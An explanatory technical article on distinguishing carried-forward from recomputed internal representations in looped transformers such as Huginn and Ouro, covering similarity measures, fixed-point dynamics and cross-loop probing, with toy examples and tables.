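# How to tell whether a neural network reuses its internal representations across repeated passes

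## What does it mean to reuse a representation across passes?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by putting lists of numbers through a long series of arithmetic steps. The lists it produces along the way are its internal representations. Some networks run the same steps several times before they finish, and each run is a pass. When researchers find something recognisable inside a network on one pass, such as a country's name or a partial sum, and find it again on the next, the network may have reused it by keeping it from the earlier pass, or it may have computed it again. The two cases can look identical to any tool that only reads the numbers.

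Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models that repeat a block of their layers.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises those vectors, one layer after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from the vector for the noun it stands for. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it does. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The vectors change with every input, and such values are called activations.

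A layer adds to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. In a simplified form of the notation in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, one layer amounts to two sums:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A hidden state is the stream's value at one position between layers or passes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints of such deletion in components that appear to read information and write its negative back. So even a transformer with no repeated passes keeps information from layer to layer by default.

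Researchers can't interpret a vector of that size just by reading it, so they look for features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, in practice usually a direction, that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. They caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept. The same content could therefore return on a later pass in a different form, and a search for the original direction would miss it.

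### Repetition over depth, time and tokens

Weight sharing means using the same parameters on every pass. A looped transformer shares weights over depth by applying one block of layers several times to the same input before it gives an output. Each repetition is called a loop. The idea goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018), by Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues. Their model repeatedly updated the vectors at all positions in parallel, using the same weights each time, and a halting mechanism set the number of steps separately for each position. On a set of question-answering tasks, the model averaged 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The model also received a signal marking the number of the current step, so the input to the shared weights differed at each step.

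Looped models have since become considerably larger. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two, with 6 and 20 billion parameters. These models run each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3), whereas most earlier looped language models ran the whole block of layers and then repeated it (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3).

Recurrent networks, an older design, repeat over time steps. The same weights run once for each item in a sequence, such as a word, and update a state that carries over to the next step.

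An ordinary language model makes one pass for each token it generates. Within a pass, each layer runs once, and each has its own weights. The model then adds the new token to its input and runs all the layers again, so the same weights produce every token.

These arrangements differ in where repeated content could come from. In a recurrent network without attention, an early input can reach a later step only through the state. If the first word of a sentence is still readable at the end, the state must have carried it there, unless it can be inferred from the later words. In an ordinary language model, attention can also retrieve what the model computed for earlier tokens, and the model can process the text again. Many looped transformers also use input injection, which feeds the encoded input into the block again at the start of every loop. Such a model can derive the same content from the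 input in each loop, and the result will look the same as if the content had been carried over from the previous loop.

### Four claims behind one word

"Reuse" can mean at least four things. To help separate these meanings, we can use a riddle that Wang and Reid (2026) gave to looped models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, "What currency does the country shaped like a boot use?" To answer by reasoning, a model has to identify the country as Italy, which the prompt doesn't name.

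One claim is that the same weights run again. This is a fact about the architecture, and anyone can check it in the code.

Reuse can also mean that the same content is readable again. Content is readable if a decoder can recover it from a hidden state. Two common decoders are probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some content from hidden states, and lenses, which turn an intermediate hidden state into a prediction over output tokens. Content is retained if it stays readable on later passes. In Ouro, a language model that runs four loops, Wang and Reid's lens showed only boots and footwear during the first loop. Italy appeared in the second loop and was still there in the third and fourth.

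Retention doesn't explain why Italy is still represented in the fourth loop. A stronger claim is that the network carried Italy forward, meaning that the hidden state preserved it from one loop to the next. The network may instead have recomputed it by going from the boot to Italy again.

The last claim is that later computation uses the content. The hidden state might encode Italy without this having any effect on the answer. High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information downstream, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns, and Barez and colleagues likewise write that probing methods in general give no causal evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers have to intervene on the network, usually through activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run or pass to see what changes.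 The result can depend heavily on which prompts the researchers pair and how they measure the change, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on method.

These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. A network might use its representation of Italy in the second loop to reach the lira and then drop it, so the representation is used but not retained. It might also recompute Italy on every loop and use it every time. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) relies on a distinction of this kind. Its experiments use looped transformers on tasks where a simulator supplies the correct answer at every position, and compare what can be read from a hidden state with what later computation can do with it.

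A model that applies the same weights on every loop can still produce different representations each time, because the input to those weights usually changes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models far beyond their normal length and measured how far the hidden states on each loop were from those on the 128th. Three of the models quickly settled into states that barely changed from loop to loop. The smaller version of Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting, even though it also applies identical weights on every loop. Identical weights may not even guarantee that the model performs the same operation each time. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examines whether a change in the hidden state entering a loop can make the same parameters do something else to the input.

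Content that persists across layers doesn't show that the layers share weights either, because the residual stream of an ordinary transformer can carry content through many layers that have no weights in common.

### A toy example

The difference between carrying forward and recomputing is easiest to see in a network whose whole state is a single number, x. On every pass the network multiplies the old state by a, multiplies the input e by b, and adds the two:

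x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·e

This is a heavily simplified looped transformer. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) writes the update of a looped model as a sum of this form, with matrices in place of a and b, plus a nonlinear term that contains the attention and feed-forward blocks. It then drops the nonlinear term to study when looping becomes unstable. In the remaining update, a sets how much of the old state carries over to the next pass, and b sets how much of the input enters.

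Let the input e be 1 and let x start at 1. Network A has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so its next state is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Network B has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so its next state is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Both stay at 1 indefinitely. A probe, a lens or a direct comparison of the states would return the same result for both networks on every pass, and even a better decoder couldn't tell them apart, because their states are identical.

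Intervening on the networks tells them apart. One way is to set e to 0 and watch the state decay. Another is to leave e at 1, overwrite the state with 0, and watch it recover.

| | Network A (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) | Network B (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, on any pass | 1 | 1 |
| Input set to 0, after one pass | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Input set to 0, after two passes | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| State overwritten with 0, after one pass | 0.1 | 0.9 |
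| State overwritten with 0, after two passes | 0.19 | 0.99 |

Network A mostly carries its state forward, and network B mostly recomputes it from the input. The results after two passes add up to 1 in each column (0.81 and 0.19, 0.01 and 0.99), and this follows from the algebra. Whenever b = 1 − a, the state after t passes is

x(t) = aᵗ·x(0) + (1 − aᵗ)·e

so aᵗ is exactly the share that comes from the old state, and the rest comes from the input. Neither network is purely one thing or the other. Over a single pass, network A takes a tenth of its state from the input, and over enough passes it too forgets where it started. "Carried forward" is a matter of degree and of how many passes one waits.

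A counterpart of *a* can be measured in trained models. Blayney and colleagues report the spectral radius of the corresponding matrix, which is the factor by which the slowest-fading direction shrinks on each pass. They found values of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for three existing language models that other researchers had converted to looping. The linear term alone would leave roughly a quarter of even the most durable content after two passes. The nonlinear term can also preserve or rebuild content, so measuring the spectral radius cannot replace an intervention. Interventions are also harder to interpret in real networks, because zeroing an input or a state may put the network in a condition it never encountered in training. The resulting damage is then little evidence of what the network normally relies on.

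### Huginn and Ouro

Two looped language models appear throughout this research. One is Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained on 800 billion tokens in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. A two-layer prelude encodes the input, a four-layer core runs as many times as the user chooses, and a two-layer coda turns the final state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the eight physical layers perform 132 layers of computation.

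Huginn's core starts from random noise. On every loop it receives the previous state and the prelude's output, which a learned matrix merges into one vector. Geiping and colleagues justify this input injection by comparing it to gradient descent, which uses the data at every step to improve a solution. If the input came in only at the start, they argue, the outcome would depend only on the starting conditions. With injection, the model followed similar trajectories from different random starts. Either toy network would do the same, because the starting state's contribution is scaled by aᵗ, which shrinks towards zero.

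During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32. The training loss, a measure of error, applied only to the final prediction, and the resulting corrections were passed back through only the last eight loops. Looping raised the finished model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0% with one loop to 34.8% with 32 under strict marking.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger version, Ouro-2.6B, runs a stack of 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. The team began with eight loops but cut them to four when training became unstable. They made the 48 layers by duplicating 24 that they had already trained. Ouro has no prelude and no input injection, so the token vectors enter only once, and each later loop starts from the previous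 loop's hidden state.

| | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 opening, 4 repeated, 2 closing | 48, all repeated |
| Number of loops | Variable; about 32 on average in training | 4 |
| Input injection | On every loop | None |
| Starting state | Random | Token vectors |
| Training loss | On the final prediction only | At every loop end |

The training loss is the other large difference. Ouro's output layer makes a prediction from the hidden state at the end of each of the four loops, and all four predictions count towards the loss. A small gate estimates how likely the model should be to stop at each loop end, and those probabilities weight the four losses. Another loss term keeps the gate from always choosing the last loop. So if a lens decodes a sensible prediction at one of Ouro's loop ends, the model was directly trained to produce one there. The same result in the middle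 of Huginn's loops would be more informative, because no loss was applied directly to those states.

Zhu and colleagues describe looping both as a deep transformer that saves parameters by sharing weights across layers and as latent reasoning, in which each loop refines a thought without putting it into words. The second description suggests that later loops build on earlier results. Both descriptions fit the same architecture, so we can't choose between them by looking at the architecture alone.

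Huginn and Ouro differ in injection, supervision and training recipe, so Wang and Reid acknowledge that they can't attribute the way Huginn maintains content to any one of these differences. The toy example's first test also has no direct counterpart on Ouro, which has no repeated input to switch off. When Wang and Reid cut Huginn's repeated input, the content they were tracking collapsed within one loop, so Huginn resembled network B.

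### What depends on the answer

Each extra loop takes computing time, so it makes sense to stop once further loops add nothing. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when the predictions from two successive loops differed by less than a small threshold. Its score on MTBench, a test of conversation, hardly changed (5.56, against 5.63 without early stopping). In Ouro, a gate determines when to stop. Stopping early leaves gaps, however, because attention at later tokens needs the states of earlier tokens, and a token that stopped at loop 10 has no state from loop 20. Huginn uses the deepest state available instead. This can work only if later computation can use a state from one loop in place of a state from another. A benchmark score tests this claim about reuse only indirectly.

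Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its hidden state, for example to make it more or less likely to refuse a request. More than half of such a change would remain after six passes in a looped model like network A, whereas a single pass would remove nine tenths of it in one like network B. Wang and Reid found that an edit to Ouro had to cover every remaining loop, because each loop tended to reconstruct the original content. On Huginn, they found that an edit acted only within a window of about two loops. Anyone who relies on a single edit as a safeguard would need to know beforehand whether later passes will preserve it.

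Reuse also matters for reading a model's reasoning. When a model reasons in writing, people can inspect the text. A looped model may do some of that work in its hidden states, and following it there requires knowing whether later loops build on the content of a given loop or ignore it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two lenses to Huginn while it did arithmetic without writing out its steps. The paper found little evidence of structured hidden reasoning but did not rule it out. Both lenses were readouts, and the paper suggested activation patching as a way to look for finer patterns that lenses might miss.

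## Do similar activations show that a representation is reused?

The simplest way to look for reuse is to record the hidden state at one layer on successive loops and measure how much it changes. A small change doesn't show that the network kept the earlier state, because it may have recomputed nearly the same one. Toy networks A and B both held their state at 1, but one mostly carried it forward and the other mostly recomputed it. Similarity measures are still useful because they show whether a loop settles, and settling limits how long an old state can affect later ones.

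### Distance and angle

Let h(r) be the hidden state at one layer and position on loop r. The most direct measure of change between loops is the straight-line distance between the two states, ‖h(r) − h(r−1)‖. The same distance is a larger relative change for a short vector than for a long one, so Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, divide it by the length of the previous state. They count a token as converged once this ratio drops below 2% and stays there for the rest of the run. Huginn's tokens converged at different depths, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. An average over a whole sentence can therefore hide positions where the state is still changing.

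Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. It is therefore misleading when a vector keeps growing. For example, a state might have two coordinates. The first starts at 1 and grows by 1 on every loop, and the second, which holds the content of interest, flips between +1 and −1.

| Loops compared | Cosine similarity | Distance |
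|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 2.24 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.98 | 2.24 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.9998 | 2.24 |

The content reverses on every loop, but the cosine similarity rises towards 1 because the growing coordinate dominates the vector. Blayney and colleagues saw this effect in randomly initialised looped transformers without input injection or residual-stream normalisation. The vectors grew without bound, so each loop's contribution became negligible by comparison and the states looked converged by cosine similarity.

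Step length can also be misleading, because steps can keep shrinking without the state ever settling. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but the total distance they cover grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues found that in the smaller Ouro model, the steps between successive loops became small, but the state never settled. They therefore mainly measure the distance from each state to a much later one.

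*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) measures the size and direction of the steps in a 12-layer model trained with layer 4, layers 5–6 and layer 7 as three separate loops. Within a loop, the steps usually became small after five to ten repetitions. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. The researchers call the steps increasingly orthogonal, though this is still well short of a right angle. The jump from one loop to the next was much larger than the average step within a loop. They conclude that a loop makes small refinements around a nearby representation, while moving to new layers causes a coarser drift.

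A state that spirals in this way can keep changing direction after its step length has levelled off, so a stopping rule based only on that length may end the loop too early. The team instead stopped the loop once the difference between consecutive steps had stayed below a threshold for two steps in a row. Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality. The team describes its evidence as observational, and it comes from a single small model. The looped groups also use Huginn's method of feeding in the input, so small steps are equally consistent with recomputation and with a preserved state.

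### Comparing many states at once

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of states are arranged. Researchers run n inputs through the model and collect the states from one loop in a matrix X and those from another loop in a matrix Y, with one row per input. They subtract the mean of each column and then compute the linear version, which *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses to compare 14 language models:

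CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a whole set of states doesn't change it.

CKA can show where a representation changes between loops. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the one large change came during the second repetition. The states before the loop and after the first repetition had a CKA similarity of 0.996, and the states after repetitions 2 to 6 had similarities of at least 0.907 with one another. Similarity between the two groups was only about 0.33 to 0.65.

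*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't show which features two states share. Suppose one direction in the hidden state has a hundred times the variance of another, unrelated direction, and the weaker one encodes the country in a riddle. If the next loop erases the weaker direction, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995. CKA is also unchanged by rotation, which is a problem in looped models. The same weights read the state on every loop, so they might not be able to use content that has rotated into new directions, even though CKA would still be 1.

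The score can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a bound on the score for two representations that share a signal when one also contains a lot of irrelevant noise. With a four-dimensional signal and 400 inputs, the bound is about 0.1. Merely duplicating or rescaling some features also changes the score, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

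CKA scores can be unreliable when they are computed from few inputs. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) used CKA on 30 maths prompts to compare the first three loops of a language model with the fourth. When training rewarded the intermediate loops, similarity to the fourth loop rose steadily from one loop to the next. When training rewarded only the outcome, similarity fell at the second loop and then recovered. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable values. With few inputs and many dimensions, ordinary linear CKA gives even two sets of independent random vectors a score near 1, because the vectors within each set are all about equally far apart.

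### Fixed points and closed paths

A state h* is a fixed point if another pass leaves it unchanged, so that F(h*) = h*, where F is the whole repeated block. The state can still change between layers inside the block. Suppose a block with layers B1, B2 and B3 returns the state X to itself. After B1 the state is B1(X), and running B2, B3 and B1 again returns B1(X) to itself. Each layer therefore has its own fixed output, and the state goes through the same sequence of values on every loop. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. Since neighbouring layers can differ greatly even at an exact fixed point, the useful comparison is between one layer and the same layer on another loop.

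Blayney and colleagues used their 128-loop runs to test whether trained models behave this way. They fed in 256 randomly chosen GSM8K questions, each followed by its reference solution, and compared each layer's state on every loop with its state on loop 128. This distance must be zero on loop 128, so the informative result is how early it reaches zero. The three models that settled quickly were Huginn, the 770-million-parameter version of Parcae, and a small Llama model that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop.

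The team also plotted the path using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most, and showed two of those directions. In the retrofitted Llama, later loops retraced the same closed curve. The plot leaves out every other direction, so it can't by itself rule out movement in them. Geiping and colleagues had used similar plots to show that some of Huginn's tokens circle without settling at a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues found that this was rare on the GSM8K test set, where only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, or 0.14% with the long system prompt from the earlier plots. They set the detection thresholds by eye and advise caution about the exact percentages.

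Attention patterns give similar results. An attention pattern is a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the distance between two such tables shows how closely they match. Over eight loops, a layer's pattern was closest to its own pattern on other loops, even in Ouro. But Blayney and colleagues prove that, with shared weights and bounded states, the change in attention can't exceed a constant times the change in the hidden state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the two changes in eight looped models. Similar attention is therefore largely a consequence of similar states and adds little independent evidence. An attention pattern also shows only where information comes from, so the information itself may differ even when the patterns match.

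Ordinary transformers tend to divide their depth into stages, with some layers mixing information across positions and later ones refining the prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often repeat these stages on every loop. They scored how evenly each layer spreads its attention, from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread, and compared the scores across one loop with those across an ordinary model's full depth. The average correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. Huginn didn't match, with a correlation of −0.24. The team attributes this to Huginn's repeated normalisation, which prevents the very large activations that produce the stages in the other models. Repeated stages are consistent with each loop redoing the same work, but also with each loop applying the same routine to new content.

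Ouro-2.6B may not drift as Ouro-1.4B does. Olszowiec and colleagues ran both models for six loops and counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. By that standard, 93–96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. The figure was 98–100% in Huginn, Parcae and a third model with input injection. However, six loops are too few to show that a token has reached a fixed point, and a step almost a quarter as long as the first may still be large.

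Replacing one loop's states with another's shows whether the remaining differences matter. Attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop. Huang and colleagues report that keeping only the final set barely changes Huginn's GSM8K accuracy but makes Ouro's collapse. The same replacement cut accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model they trained at a fixed depth. This suggests that states from different loops are largely interchangeable for this purpose near a fixed point, but it doesn't show where their content came from.

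### What makes a loop settle

Suppose something slightly displaces the state of a network that is close to a fixed point. If the update is linear, each loop multiplies the displacement by a matrix A. The spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues, determines how quickly the displacement fades in the long run. If ρ(A) is 0.5, about a thousandth of the displacement remains after ten loops. If it is 1, the displacement can persist indefinitely, and if it is above 1, some displacements grow. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian takes the place of A. It records how each component of the output responds to a small change in each component of the state, and the rule holds only near the fixed point.

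Input injection affects this directly. In a plain residual network, the old state passes through unchanged before the layers add to it, so the linear part is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix mixes the old state with the input, and Blayney and colleagues prove that a standard random initialisation tends to put the spectral radius below 1. When they tested randomly initialised 12-layer models with five seeds each, every version without injection was unstable. Injection stabilised most designs, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, so the lack of injection may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

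Blayney and colleagues then varied the spectral radius on its own. In a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, they replaced the matrix that carries the state from loop to loop with a single number, ρ. They trained versions with ρ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, plus one with the usual learned matrix. Training used about eight loops on average and never more than 16. When they ran the models for up to 128 loops, the version with ρ = 1.0 had a hidden state that kept growing, a prediction error that rose once the loop count passed the trained range, and attention stages that drifted. With ρ = 0.25, all three remained steady.

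Because the team changed only ρ, the sweep is good causal evidence that ρ controls stability. The result is also evidence against treating stability as a sign of memory. At ρ = 0.25, the linear path retains a quarter of the old state after one loop and 1/256 after four. This model's states look the most constant, yet its linear path loses the old state fastest. Its nonlinear layers could still preserve or rebuild some of the content.

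Those nonlinear layers also mean that a network with a small spectral radius may not converge. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.24 for Huginn but warn that the linear analysis doesn't strictly apply, because Huginn normalises its residual stream. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, built small networks whose linear part had a spectral radius of 0.90. As the input signal grew stronger, the leading eigenvalue of the full Jacobian still reached or crossed 1. All 15 networks in the main experiment solved the task perfectly, but their behaviour over repeated passes varied with the random initialisation. In some, a fixed point vanished at a certain signal strength, and in others the state kept moving within a bounded region.

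### Slow convergence or chaos

A similarity score describes a single trajectory. That trajectory might take small steps because it is slowly approaching a fixed point, because nothing pulls it towards or away from one, or because it is wandering chaotically within a small region. Researchers can distinguish these cases by following two almost identical states and seeing whether they move together or apart. This is measured by the Lyapunov exponent, λ, where each loop multiplies the gap by about e^λ on average.

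After four loops, the gap is 82% of its original size if λ = −0.05 and 122% if λ = +0.05, which is a small difference. After 100 loops, it is under 1% of its original size in the first case and about 150 times its original size in the second. The first system converges, and the second is chaotic if its states stay bounded.

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at ICML in 2026, computes these exponents in many directions at once for two models, Ouro-1.4B and Huginn. Ouro was mildly chaotic over the loops measured, which rules out convergence over that span. Huginn converged in every dimension. In both models, some components enlarge differences and others shrink them by almost as much. In Ouro this balance is spread over 25 components, whereas in Huginn it is between the adapter that merges the input with the state and the first layer of the core. Across eight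 training checkpoints, Huginn's convergence appeared early and persisted.

These exponents are more direct evidence about reuse than a similarity score is, because they describe whether a small difference between states grows or shrinks. In Huginn, a small change to the state in any direction dies out. In Ouro, some changes grow, so an early difference can still affect a late state, though perhaps in a form that later layers can't use.

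Changes in a hidden state can also mislead, because the state can keep moving after the part that determines the answer has stopped changing. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied small looped reasoning models whose states oscillate around a solution. In one model, they removed a slowly fading oscillation once the state was close to the solution. The rest of the state settled sooner and the decoded answer stayed the same. Suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised harmed performance, so it wasn't simply noise.

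### Why a constant state may be recomputed

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) studies networks without input injection, where the input sets only the starting state and doesn't appear in the equation for a settled state, F(h*) = h*. Labovich proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, such a network has only countably many fixed points, all isolated. The input can determine which one the network reaches, but it can't shift a fixed point to reflect a small difference in the question.

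Even that selection is hard to learn. If the Jacobian's spectral radius at the fixed point is below 1, both the training signal and the effect of a small input change on the final state shrink exponentially with the number of loops. If the radius is above 1, the loop won't reach the fixed point in practice. At exactly 1, convergence is very slow and training may become unstable.

Input injection changes the equation to F(h*, e) = h*, where e is the encoded input. When the spectral radius is below 1, the fixed point now moves smoothly with the input, by

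dh*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂e

where J is the Jacobian with respect to the state and I is the identity matrix. Labovich also shows that small changes to the starting state do not alter this fixed point. In single-layer models trained on chess, sudoku and running totals over strings of bits, the best model with injection beat the best one without it on the harder test problems. The models without injection scored 0% on the running totals, where training used 32 bits and the test used 512.

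In a model like Huginn, a flat similarity curve is more a sign of recomputation than of reuse. A stable fixed point of this kind stays constant because the network derives it from the input again on every loop, while any small trace of an earlier state fades. Ouro's drift is not evidence against retention. A model that receives its prompt only once would lose most of the prompt's detail if it settled completely, but Ouro was built for four loops and doesn't have to settle.

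A constant state can also be a real memory. Kim's networks had to classify a signal as positive or negative, and in some trials the signal disappeared partway through. A network with two stable states, one for each answer, can carry its answer forward in the hidden state after the signal has gone. Its similarity curve would be as flat as that of a network that recomputes the answer.

A third possibility is that later passes have little left to compute. *Solve the Loop* describes models trained to solve directly for a fixed point. After training, their first estimate was already close to the fixed point, and removing the repeated refinement reduced performance only slightly.

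Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt. In the Ouro models and LoopUS, another model that receives the prompt only once, noise four times as long as the state vector led to broken or unrelated text. Huginn and the two other models with input injection kept their usual rates of fluent answers and refusals even when the noise was fifty times as long. Their wording changed, overlapping with the undisturbed answer by 0.39 to 0.77, so the starting state still had some influence. The result fits recomputation, but the models with input injection already start from random noise, so their starting state contains no information about the prompt for the added noise to destroy. To test whether later loops need the content of a state halfway through, researchers would have to intervene at that point.

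## Can one decoder read the same content on every pass?

Similarity measures compare whole states, so they can't show whether one particular piece of content, such as the country in a riddle, is still there. Probes can. The usual choice is a linear probe, which researchers train on hidden states labelled with the content they are looking for:

p = softmax(A·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A and b are the learned matrix and vector, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A linear probe can only find content that lies along fixed directions in the state.

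Researchers can train a separate probe on each pass of a looped model and plot its accuracy. The plot shows when the content becomes readable and how long the model retains it, but not whether the content keeps the same form, because each probe is fitted to the states of its own pass. A stricter test trains a probe on pass i and applies it, unchanged, to pass j. Doing this for every pair of passes fills a matrix with a row for each training pass and a column for each test pass. The ordinary per-pass scores lie on the diagonal.

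### A fact that changes axes

Suppose a state has two axes and the content is a yes/no fact, stored as +1 or −1, with both answers equally common. On the first pass, axis 1 holds the fact and axis 2 holds an unrelated +1 or −1. On the second pass, the two values swap axes.

| | Tested on pass 1 | Tested on pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pass 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Trained on pass 2 | 50% | 100% |

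Each pass's own probe is perfect, but the crossed probes do no better than guessing, so the second pass kept the information but encoded it differently. If the second pass had instead kept the fact on axis 1 and flipped its sign, the crossed probes would have scored 0%. That score is as informative as 100%, because both show that the two passes use the same axis.

A network may still encode the fact when the crossed score is 50%. If the spare axis always held 0, a single probe that added the two axes would be right on both passes, and the network's next layer could add them too. Training one probe on states pooled from all passes is therefore a weaker test than crossing, because the pooled probe can succeed by learning two codes at once.

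Toy networks A and B would both produce a perfect matrix, so the matrix shows whether the code stays the same, but not why.

### Patterns in the matrix

The method comes from neuroscience. King and Dehaene called it temporal generalisation in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (2014) and applied it to recordings of electrical and magnetic brain activity, using moments in time instead of passes.

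If every classifier works at every moment, the matrix contains a square block of high scores, and the code is stable. If each classifier works only near the moment it was trained on, the high scores form a narrow diagonal. The content is then readable throughout, but different activity patterns represent it over time. A band that fades with distance from the diagonal suggests gradual drift, in which moments share less of their code the further apart they are. Variable timing can also produce such a band. In King and Dehaene's simulations, varying the onset of a response from trial to trial blurred the matrix in both directions. The same could happen in a looped model if different inputs reach the same content on different loops.

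Their simulations of a sustained code, a chain and a code that disappears and returns all gave the same scores on the diagonal and differed only in the crossed scores. Real recordings contain both diagonal and square patterns. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that either matched or differed. Classifiers could tell whether the fifth sound matched from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it, but each one worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal pattern. A later brain response, to rare and frequent melodies, gave a square pattern.

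When two decoders each work at the time they were trained on but fail at the other's, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* infers that different populations of neurons were active. King and Dehaene describe a signal that slowly strengthens while its code stays the same. A classifier trained on the strong late signal works fairly well on the weak early one, but a classifier trained on the weak signal does worse on the strong one. Researchers therefore need to test both directions before concluding that the code changed.

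Testing a classifier on a different pass from the one it was trained on can also shift all its scores so far that it puts every example in the same category. Its accuracy then drops to chance, even if it still ranks the examples correctly. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

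### Probes moved between Ouro's loops

Testing both directions reversed a conclusion about Ouro. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a version of Ouro-2.6B with extra reinforcement learning. The model processed 8,592 candidate answers to questions in five areas, including maths and coding, and a linear probe was used to pick the best candidate in each group. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time. In the table of layer 8 results, the diagonal gives each probe's accuracy on the loop it was trained on. The other cells show how many percentage points higher or lower the accuracy was when a probe from another loop replaced the tested loop's own probe.

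| Probe trained on | Tested on loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | 40% | −10.2 | −23.4 | −21.1 |
| Loop 2 | −1.7 | 56% | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| Loop 3 | −6.7 | −1.0 | 63% | +0.8 |
| Loop 4 | −4.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 | 61% |

Kirin now thinks that all four loops largely share one direction, and that the signal on loop 1 is too weak for a probe to estimate that direction well. When Kirin moved probes backwards, the loop-4 probe did nearly as well on loop 1 as loop 1's own probe, with no measurable difference at layers 16 and 24. A probe pointing in an unrelated direction would have fallen by 12 to 15 points, to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirin had only moved probes forwards and concluded, as the top row suggests, that the first loop uses a different code. King and Dehaene describe this lopsided pattern.

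However, the evidence on loop 1 is weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, above the 28% expected from guessing, and Kirin couldn't explain why. At layer 8, the real loop-1 probe scored only six points higher than the shuffled one. Kirin also notes that changes in the scale of the states, or the probes' very short training, could produce the same asymmetry. The evidence that loops 2 to 4 form a block is much clearer, because moving probes among them caused no measurable loss in either direction. Three other Ouro models showed the same losses when probes were moved forwards from loop 1, but Kirin didn't test moving probes back to loop 1 in those models.

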